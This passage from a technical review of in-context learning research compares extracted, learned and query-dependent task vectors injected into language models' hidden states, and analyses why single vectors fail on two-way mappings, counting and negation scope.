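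A related idea is that the averaged state contains much that is irrelevant to the task, such as the position and format of the prompt. Later layers rescale the hidden state, so a large irrelevant component would leave the task with a smaller share. This cannot be the full explanation, because adding the vector works on shuffled prompts even though it brings in the same irrelevant material. Evidence from Gemma 2 2B is also mixed. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that the raw sum of a set of heads' outputs scored 0.57 on antonyms, while a vector of deviations from average behavior, built from the same heads, scored 0.82. Across all tasks, though, each construction scored higher about half the time. In the much smaller GPT-2, neither produced the right answer for the query, and the deviation vector conveyed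 only the general category of answer.

One clear practical disadvantage of adding is that the vector must have a suitable size, so a function vector's strength often needs tuning. With overwriting, the replacement state comes from the same layer of the same model, so its size is already right. In 2025, a Google DeepMind team found that overwriting worked on both Gemma 3 and Qwen3, while function vectors worked on Qwen3 but not at all on Gemma 3. The team suspects that Gemma 3's hidden states grow so large in the later layers that an unscaled function vector has little effect.

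In these experiments, overwriting as Hendel and colleagues do it recovers more on GPT-J than adding as Todd and colleagues do it. The operation itself plausibly causes most of the difference. Testing this would require both adding and overwriting with the same averaged state, at the same layer and on the same queries, and varying the strength of the addition. Neither 2023 paper reports this test.

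### More demonstrations and newer models

The DeepMind results come from *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, in which Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) asked whether the vector improves as the prompt gets longer. Few-shot accuracy usually rises with the number of demonstrations. If the vector carried only the most recent demonstration, accuracy with the vector would not rise as much, and its recovery ratio would fall.

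Li, Campbell and colleagues tested 14 short tasks on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Some tasks, such as antonyms and capitals, come from the earlier papers, and others involve picking, locating or counting items in a list. Most tasks had 512 queries, ten times as many as Hendel and colleagues seem to have used. For each task, they chose the layer using 50 queries with eight demonstrations per prompt, and kept those queries out of the final test. They then tested overwriting with vectors from prompts with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 demonstrations. They compared each result with a few-shot prompt that had the same number of demonstrations, which avoids the mismatch that inflates some other recovery figures.

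On 12 of the 14 tasks, the ratio stayed fairly stable as demonstrations were added. Going from one demonstration to 32 improved the vector about as much as it improved the prompt, so one position in one layer can hold information from many demonstrations. The two exceptions were tasks that ask how many colors or fruits are in a list of three words. On those, the vector recovered less than half of few-shot accuracy even with 32 demonstrations.

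As the number of demonstrations rose, vectors from different prompts for the same task generally became more alike in Gemma 3, as one would expect if each prompt gave a noisy estimate of the same vector. In some Qwen3 models they became more varied, but the recovery ratio still held up on most tasks, so vectors evidently don't need to converge to a single point to work.

Qwen3 had more failures. At 32 demonstrations, four tasks were below half of few-shot accuracy in all three sizes tested (4, 8 and 14 billion parameters): the counting tasks, English to French, and choosing the first of five words. The failure on choosing the first word is surprising because every model Hendel and colleagues tested could copy the first item of a list, and the LLaMA models could often do it zero-shot. English to French was also among the weaker tasks for function vectors on GPT-J, and Pythia 2.8B recovered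 less than half of its few-shot accuracy on it. Li, Campbell and colleagues accept only an exact match with one reference answer, which is harsh on translation, but they score the few-shot run the same way, so harsh scoring alone should not produce a low ratio.

A useful vector can come from written instructions as well as from demonstrations. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025), function vectors extracted from instructions raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Whatever these vectors recover, the model cannot have learned it from examples in the prompt, which fits the view of Todd and colleagues that a function vector triggers a procedure the model already has.

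### Relations between objects in pictures

Function vectors also work to some extent in vision-language models, but the recovery ratio is a poor measure there because accuracy is low even with demonstrations. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on pictures of six objects. The models were given the name of one object and had to name the one above, below, left or right of it, with four demonstration pictures indicating which relation was meant. On pictures of objects that had not appeared during extraction, Qwen3-VL scored 23.3% with the vector and 21.3% with the four demonstrations. OpenFlamingo scored 11% and 9.4%.

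The recovery ratios are 1.09 and 1.17, but neither model had learned much from the demonstrations, since naming one of the other five objects at random would be right 20% of the time. Fu and colleagues then adjusted the vector by gradient descent on 1,000 training images, without changing the model's weights. On the same unfamiliar objects, OpenFlamingo improved only to 13.6%, while Qwen3-VL reached 72.2%, more than three times its few-shot accuracy. Tuning the vector used far more labelled data than a four-shot prompt contains. Even so, Qwen3-VL was evidently capable of much higher accuracy than it reached with the demonstrations, and a single vector was enough to achieve it.

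## Can a better vector close the remaining gap?

When an injected vector falls short of the few-shot prompt, the researcher may have extracted a poor vector although a better one exists, or no single vector inserted at that place would do. To separate these explanations, let V* be the highest accuracy that any single vector could reach at a given layer and token. The shortfall then has two parts:

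F − V = (F − V*) + (V* − V)

The first bracket is the limit of capacity, and the second is estimation error. Nobody can try every possible vector, so V* is unknown, but a researcher can search for a good vector by optimization. The best vector must do at least as well as the learned one, so the learned vector's accuracy on fresh queries is a lower bound on V*, apart from sampling error. If that accuracy matches the few-shot prompt's, capacity wasn't the problem. If it falls short, the cause could still be either limited capacity or estimation error, because the search may have missed a better vector.

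### Training the vector directly

*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* applies this test to seven tasks with short answers. Three are word tasks (naming capital cities, giving antonyms, and giving a word's first letter in upper case). The other four are classification tasks, one on the sentiment of film reviews, one on the type of a question, and two on whether one sentence follows from another.

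The experimenters add a vector θ to the last token's hidden state at one layer while the model reads a bare query. They then adjust θ by gradient descent, leaving the model's weights alone, to minimize

loss(θ) = −log P(y | x, θ)

over training pairs of a query x and its correct answer y. The loss falls as the model gives the right answer a higher probability. For antonyms, the experimenters train on 240 pairs, use another 160 to decide when to stop, and test on 400 more. No few-shot prompt is involved at any stage.

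At the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the learned vector averaged 83.5%, compared with just under 80% for a prompt with eight demonstrations. An extracted task vector scored 37.8% and a function vector 37.3%. (The task vector here is the few-shot state minus the zero-shot state, so adding it in effect replaces the zero-shot state with the few-shot one.) The extracted task vector's estimation error at this layer is therefore at least 45.7 points, and capacity explains none of the average shortfall.

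Using a fixed layer probably exaggerates the difference, since Hendel and colleagues chose the best layer for each task. The learned vector did better at every layer, but its lead was largest in the late layers, where extracted vectors do badly. If each method used its best layer, the gap would likely be smaller than 46 points.

Three larger models give a less uniform result, again with the vector at the middle layer. The last column is calculated from the others.

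| Model | Zero-shot (%) | Learned vector (%) | Few-shot (%) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2.5 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.5 | 75.6 | 85.4 | 0.86 |
| Yi 34B | 14.8 | 81.4 | 81.3 | 1.00 |

On Qwen2.5 32B, the learned vector fell ten points short of the few-shot prompt. Five learned vectors, one at each of the last five tokens, raised accuracy to 87.2%, above the few-shot prompt. One vector may have been too little for this model, or a single vector at another layer might have been enough.

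Training can miss much better vectors, as an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B shows. Training separate vectors for the last five tokens at every fourth layer gave an accuracy of only 51.4%. These positions include the last token at the middle layer, so copying the single learned vector there and setting all the others to zero would have given 83.5%. The 32-point shortfall therefore comes from training rather than a lack of capacity. The paper suggests overfitting on the three word tasks as a possible cause. A single vector could have the same problem without anyone noticing.

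### What the later layers do with the vector

Each attention head above the insertion layer can read the vector at the last token, multiply it by two fixed weight matrices (the head's OV circuit), and add the result to the hidden state. To test this route, the experimenters summed these products over all later heads and injected the rescaled sum in place of the learned vector. This restored much of the accuracy in five of the eight models. In all eight, disabling the 10% of heads that contributed most did far more damage than disabling a random 10%.

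The experimenters next asked whether the combined effect of the later layers is simple. Using film reviews, they fitted a matrix W_ℓ to predict how a vector inserted at layer ℓ changes the final hidden state:

final state with θ − final state without θ ≈ W_ℓ θ

One vector is not enough to fit a matrix, so they also used many noisy copies of θ. They then factored W_ℓ into a rotation and a stretch, which is possible for any square matrix. They found that the rotation matters most for vectors inserted early. When they converted an early vector directly into word scores, the top entries were usually unrelated fragments such as "arith", but after the rotation, the top entries were task-related words. Vectors inserted late already pointed toward "positive" and "negative", and the remaining layers mainly changed their length. In Qwen2.5 32B and Yi 34B, though, even the late vectors gave mostly unrelated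 words.

As a check, the experimenters used W_ℓ to build a substitute vector designed only to raise the scores of "positive" and "negative" together. It did about as well as the learned vector at most layers. Since the substitute was not designed to favor either label, the model presumably chose between them based on the review. The model can already distinguish good reviews from bad ones, and the bare prompt mainly fails to make clear which words count as answers. Much of the learned vector's gain on this task therefore comes from getting the model to answer in the right form.

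A transfer test gives a similar impression. A vector trained on a sentence-pair task with the labels "true", "maybe" and "false" scored 46.2% on the other sentence-pair task, which uses only "true" and "false", and between 0% and 1.3% on the five remaining tasks. The researchers conclude that transfer depends on shared labels. Random guessing between "true" and "false" would score about 50%, so the vector may have transferred only the labels.

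### Many vectors and 128 trained numbers

Li and colleagues compare only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so the model can't raise its score just by learning which words to use. Their method, Implicit In-Context Learning, comes close to few-shot accuracy under this stricter scoring, but it injects much more than one vector.

The method runs each demonstration through the model on its own. At the demonstration's last token, it records the output of the attention heads and the output of the perceptron in every layer, then averages each over the demonstrations. Call the averages ā_ℓ and m̄_ℓ. When the model later reads a bare query, its hidden state at each token follows a modified rule:

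h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (λ_a ā_ℓ + β_a a_ℓ) + (λ_m m̄_ℓ + β_m m_ℓ)

Here a_ℓ and m_ℓ are the outputs the model computes for the query. Each layer has its own four multipliers, which gradient descent fits using the same demonstrations and their labels. With both λ at 0 and both β at 1, the rule reduces to a zero-shot run.

Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, so the method stores 64 vectors, or 262,144 numbers, compared with 4,096 for a task vector. It adds them at every token and trains 128 multipliers. The β multipliers also change how strongly the model's own layers contribute, so the method is partly a light form of fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues fixed β at 1 and allowed only positive λ, accuracy fell from 75.1% to 63.6%.

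Averaged over nine classification tasks, the full method reached 75.1% accuracy, against 58.1% zero-shot and 76.4% few-shot, so it closed 0.93 of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot. But this average depends heavily on one task, classifying sentences as subjective or objective, where the method scored 73.8% and the few-shot prompt scored 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. Without that task, the averages are 59.0% zero-shot, 75.3% with the method and 79.3% few-shot, and the method closes 0.80 of the gap. On emotion classification, the method was still almost 12 points behind the few-shot prompt.

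Injecting in fewer places gives up much of the gain:

| What Li and colleagues inject, Llama 2 7B | Accuracy (%) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, at all layers and tokens | 75.1 | 0.93 |
| Perceptron vectors only | 70.3 | 0.67 |
| Attention vectors only | 67.0 | 0.48 |
| Both kinds, last token only | 66.8 | 0.47 |
| Both kinds, middle third of the layers only | 64.1 | 0.33 |

An ordinary task vector scored 66.2% in the same comparison, about the same as the last-token version, which uses 64 vectors. The near-match with few-shot prompting is therefore evidence that demonstrations can be condensed into a fixed set of vectors, but not that one vector would be enough.

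### A different vector for each query

Kwon and colleagues keep the injection at one token and one layer but let the vector depend on the query. They call their method the Linear Task Vector and abbreviate it LTV, which is also the abbreviation for the learned task vectors described above. The two have little in common. The Linear Task Vector is the product of a matrix W and the final hidden state h(x) of the bare query:

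v(x) = W h(x)

To find W, Kwon and colleagues take 30 demonstrations and 256 unlabelled queries. They run each query with and without the demonstrations and record the final hidden state both times. They then choose the W that minimizes

Σ_j ‖ h_few(x_j) − h(x_j) − W h(x_j) ‖² + λ ‖W‖²

The first term is the error in predicting what the demonstrations change. The second keeps the entries of W small, which matters because 256 queries are too few to determine the roughly 17 million entries of W in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. This is ridge regression, so W can be computed from a formula, without gradient descent. Kwon and colleagues measure the divergence from the few-shot run's probabilities. They prove that it is at most a constant times the square root of the mean squared error in the hidden states, so reducing the error lowers this bound.

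This vector must depend on the query because it is added at the end of the model. If U is the model's output matrix, adding a fixed vector c there changes the scores from U h(x) to U h(x) + U c. The shift is the same for every query, so it can correct a general bias toward one label but can't otherwise respond to the query. Kwon and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, using the average difference between few-shot and zero-shot states as c. It scored 55.7%, below the zero-shot 63.5%, while the linear map scored 75.2%. A fixed vector could still work at an earlier layer, where later layers can combine it with information about the query.

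A linear map fitted this way to 256 queries can produce vectors that vary in up to 256 independent directions, so it is not equivalent to a single vector.

The linear map's lead over the best competing method averages 5.7 percentage points in accuracy across five models and eight classification benchmarks. The paper's headline figure is an average improvement of 9.2% on the same models and benchmarks, but that figure is in percentage points and comes from one model, Llama 2 13B, where the linear map scored 79.5% and the best competing method 70.2%. The table gives average accuracy on the eight benchmarks, and the last column is calculated from the others.

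| Model | Zero-shot (%) | Best competitor (%) | Tuned Implicit ICL (%) | Linear map (%) | Few-shot (%) | Gap closed by linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.2 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 77.6 | 84.7 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 8B | 69.7 | 76.0 | 72.1 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 0.61 |
| Llama 2 7B | 60.4 | 68.3 | 77.3 | 71.2 | 75.9 | 0.69 |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.2 | 70.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 83.0 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 70.8 | 71.8 | 75.5 | 82.7 | 0.62 |

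The main comparison includes Implicit In-Context Learning with its multipliers left at their starting values. The fourth column shows its scores after Kwon and colleagues tuned the multipliers by the original procedure. With tuning, the linear map's 9.2-point lead on Llama 2 13B becomes a one-point deficit, but the linear map still scores higher on the three newer models. Its lead over the extracted vectors also shrinks when every method may use the same 256 queries. On Llama 3.1 8B, that lead falls from 4.7 points to 2.9, although the other methods had the labels for those queries and the linear map did not.

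The linear map remains 3.5 to 7.2 points below the few-shot prompt. Replacing the matrix with a more flexible 16-layer network helped somewhat, raising accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B to 79.4%, still 3.3 points short. On tasks with longer outputs (translation, summarization and mathematical word problems), the best version for each task closed only 23% to 29% of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores.

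### Where does the extra accuracy come from?

A trained vector can contain information that the demonstrations don't. The learned antonym vector was trained on 240 pairs, while the few-shot prompt had eight. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, training a vector for use on top of an eight-demonstration prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B from just under 80% to 84.6%, so the vector must have contributed something beyond the demonstrations. Extracted vectors made the same prompt worse. On film reviews, a vector inserted at the lowest layer scored 92.9%, slightly above the 91.6% for a minimal version of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. Training a vector is fine-tuning with very few parameters, so it's unsurprising that it can beat a short prompt when it has more data.

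The amount of data seems to matter. Li and colleagues tested prompt tuning, which trains an extra input vector placed before the query, with about 4,100 trainable numbers. Trained only on the demonstrations, usually five per class, it averaged 54.9%, worse than no training. The comparison is loose because this vector is added at the input rather than at a middle layer, but it would be worth knowing how well a learned middle-layer vector does when trained only on the demonstrations.

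Implicit In-Context Learning uses no data beyond the demonstrations, but here too training adds something that the extracted vectors lack. Accuracy hardly changed (74.4%) when Li and colleagues gave the demonstrations random labels while extracting the vectors, but it fell to 46.9% when they used random labels while training the 128 multipliers. The correct pairing of inputs with labels therefore affects accuracy almost entirely through the multipliers.

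The information can even come from another model. In one experiment, Kwon and colleagues fitted the linear map so that Qwen2.5 7B, given only the query, would imitate the word scores that Qwen2.5 72B gave with ten demonstrations. They added the correction to the smaller model's word scores instead of its hidden state. On the subjectivity task, the smaller model then reached 90.2%, compared with 76.0% with its own few-shot prompt, so the correction doesn't represent what the smaller model had learned from its demonstrations.

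None of this weakens the lower bound. An injected vector can reach 83.5%, however it was found, so extracted vectors score low on those seven tasks mostly because they are poorly estimated. The bound applies only to the tasks tested, and there may be others that no single vector can handle, particularly if *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* is right that an injected vector acts like one demonstration. A learned vector shows what a vector can trigger in the model, but it need not resemble anything the model computes from a prompt.

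*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* argues that injecting its vectors resembles few-shot prompting, because the vectors move the hidden states toward those of a few-shot run. It measures three things at each layer: whether the hidden state already gives the right label, how far the right label leads the wrong one, and how closely the state aligns with the label words in general. But any vector that made the model answer correctly would tend to raise all three by the last layer. The case for a resemblance would be stronger if the two runs also shared something that correct answers don't require, such as making the same mistakes.

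A cleaner test would combine the two approaches. An experimenter could train one fixed vector at a middle layer to reproduce the few-shot run's output probabilities on unlabelled queries, keeping the same demonstrations in the few-shot prompt throughout. They would then measure the divergence between the two runs' output probabilities on new queries. Because training would not use the correct answers to the queries, the vector could not improve by learning the task from extra labels. A close match would show that one vector can reproduce the effect of those demonstrations on the model's answers. None of the three papers reports this experiment.

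## Which short tasks defeat a single vector, and why?

One vector can make Llama-7B turn lower-case letters into capitals, and another can make it do the reverse. But when the demonstrations mix both directions, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", accuracy with a single vector drops to 0.55. The model can infer the rule, since it still answers correctly every time with the few-shot prompt. Length doesn't explain the drop either, since the answer is one letter.

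A single vector also does poorly on several other short tasks, including sorting words into categories, counting items in a list, and finding the part of a sentence that "not" applies to. The evidence suggests at least two limits behind these failures, and on some of these tasks the few-shot prompt does badly as well.

### Mappings that run in both directions

The letter test comes from *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, which makes harder, mixed tasks by combining a mapping with its inverse. Each query still has exactly one right answer because its form shows which mapping applies. For example, the answer to a capital D is a lowercase d. The table gives accuracies for Llama-7B with ten demonstrations. Each cell lists the task-vector score, then the few-shot score, and the last column gives the ratio of the two scores on the mixed task.

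| Task | Forward | Backward | Mixed | Recovery ratio, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present ↔ gerund (go, going) | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.41 / 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Lower ↔ upper case | 0.91 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.55 / 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Present ↔ past participle (go, gone) | 0.82 / 0.82 | 0.65 / 0.94 | 0.33 / 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Present ↔ past | 0.91 / 0.98 | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.63 |
| English ↔ French | 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.35 / 0.54 | 0.65 |
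| English ↔ Italian | 0.78 / 0.84 | 0.74 / 0.82 | 0.47 / 0.70 | 0.67 |
| English ↔ Spanish | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.75 / 0.89 | 0.43 / 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Singular ↔ plural | 0.78 / 0.88 | 0.89 / 0.94 | 0.51 / 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.73 / 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.98 |

In 15 of the 16 one-way tests, the vector recovers at least 0.84 of few-shot accuracy. On the eight mixed tasks with two distinct directions, it never recovers more than 0.67. It does much better on antonyms and copying, the two tasks in which forward and backward are the same operation.

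With letters, the vector can lead to the right letter but doesn't distinguish between upper and lower case, so it has kept the letter-to-letter mapping but lost the direction. The other scores fit this description well. If half the queries go each way, and the vector is as accurate as in the one-way tests but gets the direction right only half the time, mixed accuracy should be half the average of the two one-way scores. Over the eight tasks, this predicts an average of 0.42, which matches the observed average. The exact match is partly luck, because individual tasks differ from the prediction by up to 0.14. A vector that always pushed in the same direction would also give about 0.42, and accuracy alone can't distinguish that from guessing the direction.

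The same calculation shows that some of the mixed tasks are poor tests. If the few-shot prompt conveyed the two tenses but not the direction, it would score 0.49 on the present–past task, and it scores 0.52. The model has therefore hardly learned the two-way rule from its demonstrations, so a vector's failure on this task doesn't show that a vector can't carry the rule. The French and past-participle tasks are only slightly better tests. The strongest evidence comes from letter case, gerunds, plurals and Italian, where few-shot accuracy is at least 0.70.

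### Why a blend of demonstrations would lose the direction

According to the paper, an injected vector acts like a single demonstration that the model makes by blending the demonstrations in the prompt. The June 2025 version called this the linear combination conjecture, and the version for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference calls it "Task Vectors as Representative Demonstrations". A blend of "a → A" and "B → b" would look something like "a or B → A or b", which doesn't show which output belongs to which input.

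The mathematical argument uses a simplified transformer with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. In this setting a task is a hidden matrix that turns an input vector x into an output vector y. Collect the inputs of n demonstrations as the columns of a matrix X and the outputs as the columns of Y. Apart from scaling, one layer of linear attention answers a new query x by adding up the demonstrated outputs, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query:

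prediction = Σ_i y_i (x_i · x) = Y Xᵀ x

The paper then looks at prompts in which an arrow token separates input from output. It shows that training can settle on a solution in which the first layer collects a weighted sum of the demonstrations at the arrow. With β for the list of weights, the arrow holds a blended input Xβ and a blended output Yβ. If an experimenter copies this state into a bare prompt, the rest of the model has one demonstration to work with, and the prediction becomes

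prediction = Yβ (Xβ)ᵀ x

The matrix Yβ(Xβ)ᵀ is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. This means that every vector it outputs is a multiple of Yβ.

Such a matrix can't handle a two-way mapping. Suppose W has rank one, x and y are not zero, and W maps each to the other, so y = Wx and x = Wy. Both x and y are outputs of W, so they lie on the same line, and y = cx for some number c. Apply W to both sides:

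Wy = cWx, and therefore x = cy = c²x

So c² = 1, which means a rank-one matrix can swap x and y only if y = x or y = −x.

The full prompt avoids this limit because its demonstrations remain separate. YXᵀ is a sum of n rank-one matrices, one for each demonstration, and can have rank as high as n if the vectors have at least n entries. The simplified model can predict well without the blend, but the blend becomes useful when training randomly deletes tokens, because it can replace demonstrations that may be missing.

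There is some evidence that real language models form a blend of this kind. The experimenters multiplied each attention weight by the gradient of the loss to estimate roughly how much each connection matters. The final arrow collected information from the demonstrations just before the layer where injection works best, and later demonstrations counted for more than earlier ones. The theory predicts this pattern when each token can attend only to earlier ones. But the rank-one limit comes entirely from how the simplified model uses the blend, and the measurement reveals little about how the higher layers of real models use it.

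### Does the proof carry over to real models?

If it did, it would also rule out most one-way tasks, which a rank-one matrix can't perform either. Every prediction would be a multiple of Yβ, so "Japan" and "Peru" would give the same vector apart from its length and sign. When these predictions were converted into word scores, at most two different words could ever rank first. Yet the capitals vector of Hendel and colleagues recovered 0.98 of few-shot accuracy in LLaMA 13B. The proof seems to separate one-way from two-way mappings only because it considers one pair of vectors at a time, and a rank-one matrix can always map a single x to a single y.

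Real models get around the limit because their later layers are nonlinear and store a great deal of knowledge. The vector needn't contain the capital of Japan if it can make those layers retrieve it. So the proof doesn't rule out another vector that makes them swap the case of a letter. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) cites the result as showing that task vectors are restricted to rank-one predictors, but this is true only of the simplified model.

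A weaker version of the explanation could still hold. If the vector is roughly an average over demonstrations, it can lose the information about which input went with which output, whatever the ranks involved. That would be enough to explain the failure on letters.

The antonym result doesn't fit the rank-one account well. The paper treats antonyms as the case y = −x, which requires the model to represent "sad" as roughly the negative of "happy". I doubt that it does, since opposites appear in much the same sentences and word vectors learned from text often place them close together. A simpler explanation is that "give the opposite" is the same instruction for "happy" and for "sad", so averaging the demonstrations doesn't lose a direction.

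This also fits the view of Todd and colleagues that an injected vector triggers a procedure the model already has. Internet text contains plenty of antonyms and capitals but rather little case-swapping. On this view, the two-way vectors fail because the model has no ready-made procedure for them to trigger. But the model swaps case perfectly when given the demonstrations, so it must have some way of doing it, perhaps one that uses individual demonstrations.

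Another test is to compare the vector with one ordinary demonstration. The scores are for Llama-13B, and the vectors come from ten-demonstration prompts.

| Task group | With vector (%) | One demonstration (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 68.80 | 69.50 | −0.70 |
| Algorithmic | 86.20 | 73.67 | +12.53 |
| Translation | 73.53 | 57.80 | +15.73 |
| Linguistic | 85.24 | 56.22 | +29.02 |
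| Two-way mappings | 50.67 | 44.76 | +5.91 |

The vector beats a single demonstration in four of the five groups, by as much as 29 points. This fits the conjecture, because a blend of demonstrations can be clearer than any one of them. A single pair such as "go → went" might illustrate past tenses or loosely related words, while a blend of ten verbs is less ambiguous. The vector's small advantage on two-way mappings also fits, because no blend can show both directions clearly. But almost any score would be compatible with the conjecture, because it includes no advance estimate of how good a representative demonstration should be. Its most specific prediction is that the vector will fail on tasks that need two different demonstrations.

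### Is there simply too little room?

*Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) provides evidence against another possible cause of failure, a tight limit on how many rules a single vector can hold. The experimenters used backpropagation to train one vector to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct perform several tasks, and added tasks to see when accuracy would collapse. The vector, which has 4,096 numbers, handled up to nine tasks without measurable loss. Nine was the most they tried, so the real limit may be much higher.

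The experiment's relevance to two-way mappings depends on whether those nine tasks share inputs. If each task has its own kind of input, the model must use the query to determine which task applies, as case-swapping requires. If the tasks share inputs and the model gives several answers at once, the experiment shows that a vector can hold many rules, but not that the model can select between them.

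Either way, that vector was trained, while the vectors that failed on two-way tasks were extracted from a few-shot prompt. Training a vector for case-swapping would be a more direct test. If the trained vector reached 100%, the extracted vector would have failed only because the final arrow in the prompt doesn't hold the information needed for the task in usable form.

### Categories that need more than one demonstration

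The 2024 experiments on label words showed a second kind of failure. An averaged vector matched few-shot accuracy on a knowledge task, but on categorization, accuracy with the vector stayed near 50%. The experimenters attribute the low accuracy to rules that become clear only from several demonstrations together.

In a task with arbitrary labels, such as "cat → 1, oak → 2, dog → 1, fern → 2", a single demonstration like "cat → 1" doesn't show what 2 is for, or even whether 1 stands for animals or for short words. By contrast, "France → Paris" alone is a fairly good guide to the answer for "Japan". If the model averages all four demonstrations, it keeps the information that the inputs are animals and plants and the outputs are 1 and 2, but it may lose which label goes with which category, a problem closely parallel to the one with case-swapping.

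The label-word experiments also suggest that the missing information is spread across the positions of the demonstrations' labels. Each demonstration first passes its information to the position of its own label, where it forms a vector the experimenters call a local task vector. On some tasks, these local vectors combine in later layers into one vector for the whole task. On categorization they don't, so the final token never has a complete summary to extract. The experimenters therefore tried patching the hidden states at the labels instead, which gives each demonstration its own vector.

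Single vectors don't fail on all classification tasks. The learned vectors in the previous section did well on film reviews, where the model already associates favorable reviews with the label "positive", so the vector doesn't have to encode which label goes with which category.

### What a full prompt can do for each query

Attention offers a way to use separate demonstrations without averaging them in advance. Xiong and colleagues derive an exact formula for what demonstrations contribute to one attention head. Let α_i be the share of the head's attention that goes to token i, and v_i the vector it reads there. Its output on the few-shot prompt is

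u = w u′ + b, where b = Σ α_i v_i, summed over the demonstration tokens

Here u′ is what the head would output with the demonstrations hidden, and w is the share of its attention on the other tokens. The formula follows because the attention shares add up to 1. If a head gives 70% of its attention to the demonstrations, then w is 0.3, and hiding the demonstrations would multiply each remaining share by 1/0.3.

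The shares α_i depend on the query. With "D" as the query, a head could give most of its attention to "B → b" and little to "a → A", so that b carries information about lower-casing. With "d" it could do the opposite. A fixed injected vector is the same for both queries. Later layers can still combine it with the query, but they cannot select the relevant demonstrations.

Heads may not do this on the tasks where vectors fail. Xiong and colleagues found that w and b varied so little between queries within a task that they could average them over queries and reuse the averages on new ones. Their eight tasks include putting text in capitals but not swapping case, so the stability may not extend to mixed tasks. One test would be to measure b separately for "d" and "D". If it hardly changed, selecting demonstrations would be a poor explanation for the model's success on case-swapping.

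The stable values are still not equivalent to one vector, because Xiong and colleagues store them for every head at every layer and at several kinds of position, including the query's own tokens. They report that leaving out individual sites does the most damage at a few combinations of layer and token, and that these combinations differ between tasks. Injecting at one fixed place may therefore miss much of the demonstrations' effect, even where that effect is nearly constant.

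### Counting

When Gemma 3 had to count the colors or fruits in a list, as in "snake, gold, indigo → two", its few-shot accuracy improved substantially with more demonstrations, but the vectors of Li, Campbell and colleagues recovered less than half of that accuracy.

Blending doesn't explain this very well. All the demonstrations show the same rule in the same direction, so averaging them should make the rule clearer. The small set of possible answers isn't the cause either. Closely related tasks that ask for the position of the only color or fruit in a list, as in "monkey, oryx, white → third", also have just a few possible answers, and they weren't among Gemma 3's failures. Neither was stating the number of letters in a word, so producing a number is not a problem in itself.

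Li, Campbell and colleagues suspect that counting colors requires the model to track intermediate results. The model may not compress this process into the last token's state, or it may do so in a form that injection cannot restart. They also consider whether overwriting that state erases partial results that the lower layers had stored there. Function vectors are added to the state, so they keep those results, but counting remained difficult with them too. This is some evidence against the erasure explanation, although their function vectors worked only on Qwen3.

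Counting the colors in a list may be harder than locating one because of how attention works. In "monkey, oryx, white", a head that attends to colors can put nearly all its attention on "white" and read off its position. In "snake, gold, indigo", the same head would divide its attention between two colors and output an average of the information at their positions. Attention weights always add up to 1, so two colors don't produce a bigger total than one. The model can get the count in other ways, such as comparing colors with non-colors, but this takes another step. If the vector is injected at a middle layer, there may be too few layers left for that step.

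The demonstrations can also help earlier, while the model is reading the list. In a few-shot run, the tokens "gold" and "indigo" can attend to the demonstrations, so the model may already treat them as things to count before it reaches the end of the query. In the zero-shot run, the model reads the same list with no hint that colors matter, and a vector injected at the last token cannot change how it processed the earlier tokens. Xiong and colleagues found that the query's own tokens are important, which fits this idea, though they didn't test counting. This can't be the whole explanation, because finding the position of a color would benefit from the same preparation.

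Qwen3 has trouble with the same two tasks. Its other failures are choosing the first of five words and translating English into French, and neither task seems to require counting or a choice between two directions. Failures that appear in one model family but not another are a weak basis for any general theory about tasks.

### Negation

Negation looks at first like another case where a vector can carry a simple rule but not a structured one. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested GPT-J and Qwen3 4B on sentences from a collection of reviews. One task was to find the negation word, such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often". In the other tasks, the model had to identify the negation's scope, the part of the sentence it affects, by copying it out, putting brackets around it, or giving only its last word,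 here "often". In a fourth scope task, the model had to label every token 0 or 1, but neither model ever got this right with few-shot prompting, so Yanaka and Yamamoto left it out of the vector tests.

Like Todd and colleagues, Yanaka and Yamamoto scored vectors only on sentences the model had answered correctly with ten demonstrations. Vectors reached about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3 on finding the negation word, but between 0% and 50% on the scope tasks. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the difficulty of the scope tasks could come either from having to extract several tokens or from the concept of scope itself.

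The few-shot scores make me cautious about both halves of the contrast. The last column gives the accuracy of a rule that requires no understanding of the sentence: always answer "not", take everything from the negation word onward, or give the last word of the sentence.

| Task | GPT-J, ten demonstrations (%) | Qwen3 4B, ten demonstrations (%) | Simple rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the negation word | 62.0 | 64.3 | 64.7 |
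| Copy out the scope | 56.9 | 76.0 | 55.7 |
| Put brackets around the scope | 22.6 | 69.8 | 55.7 |
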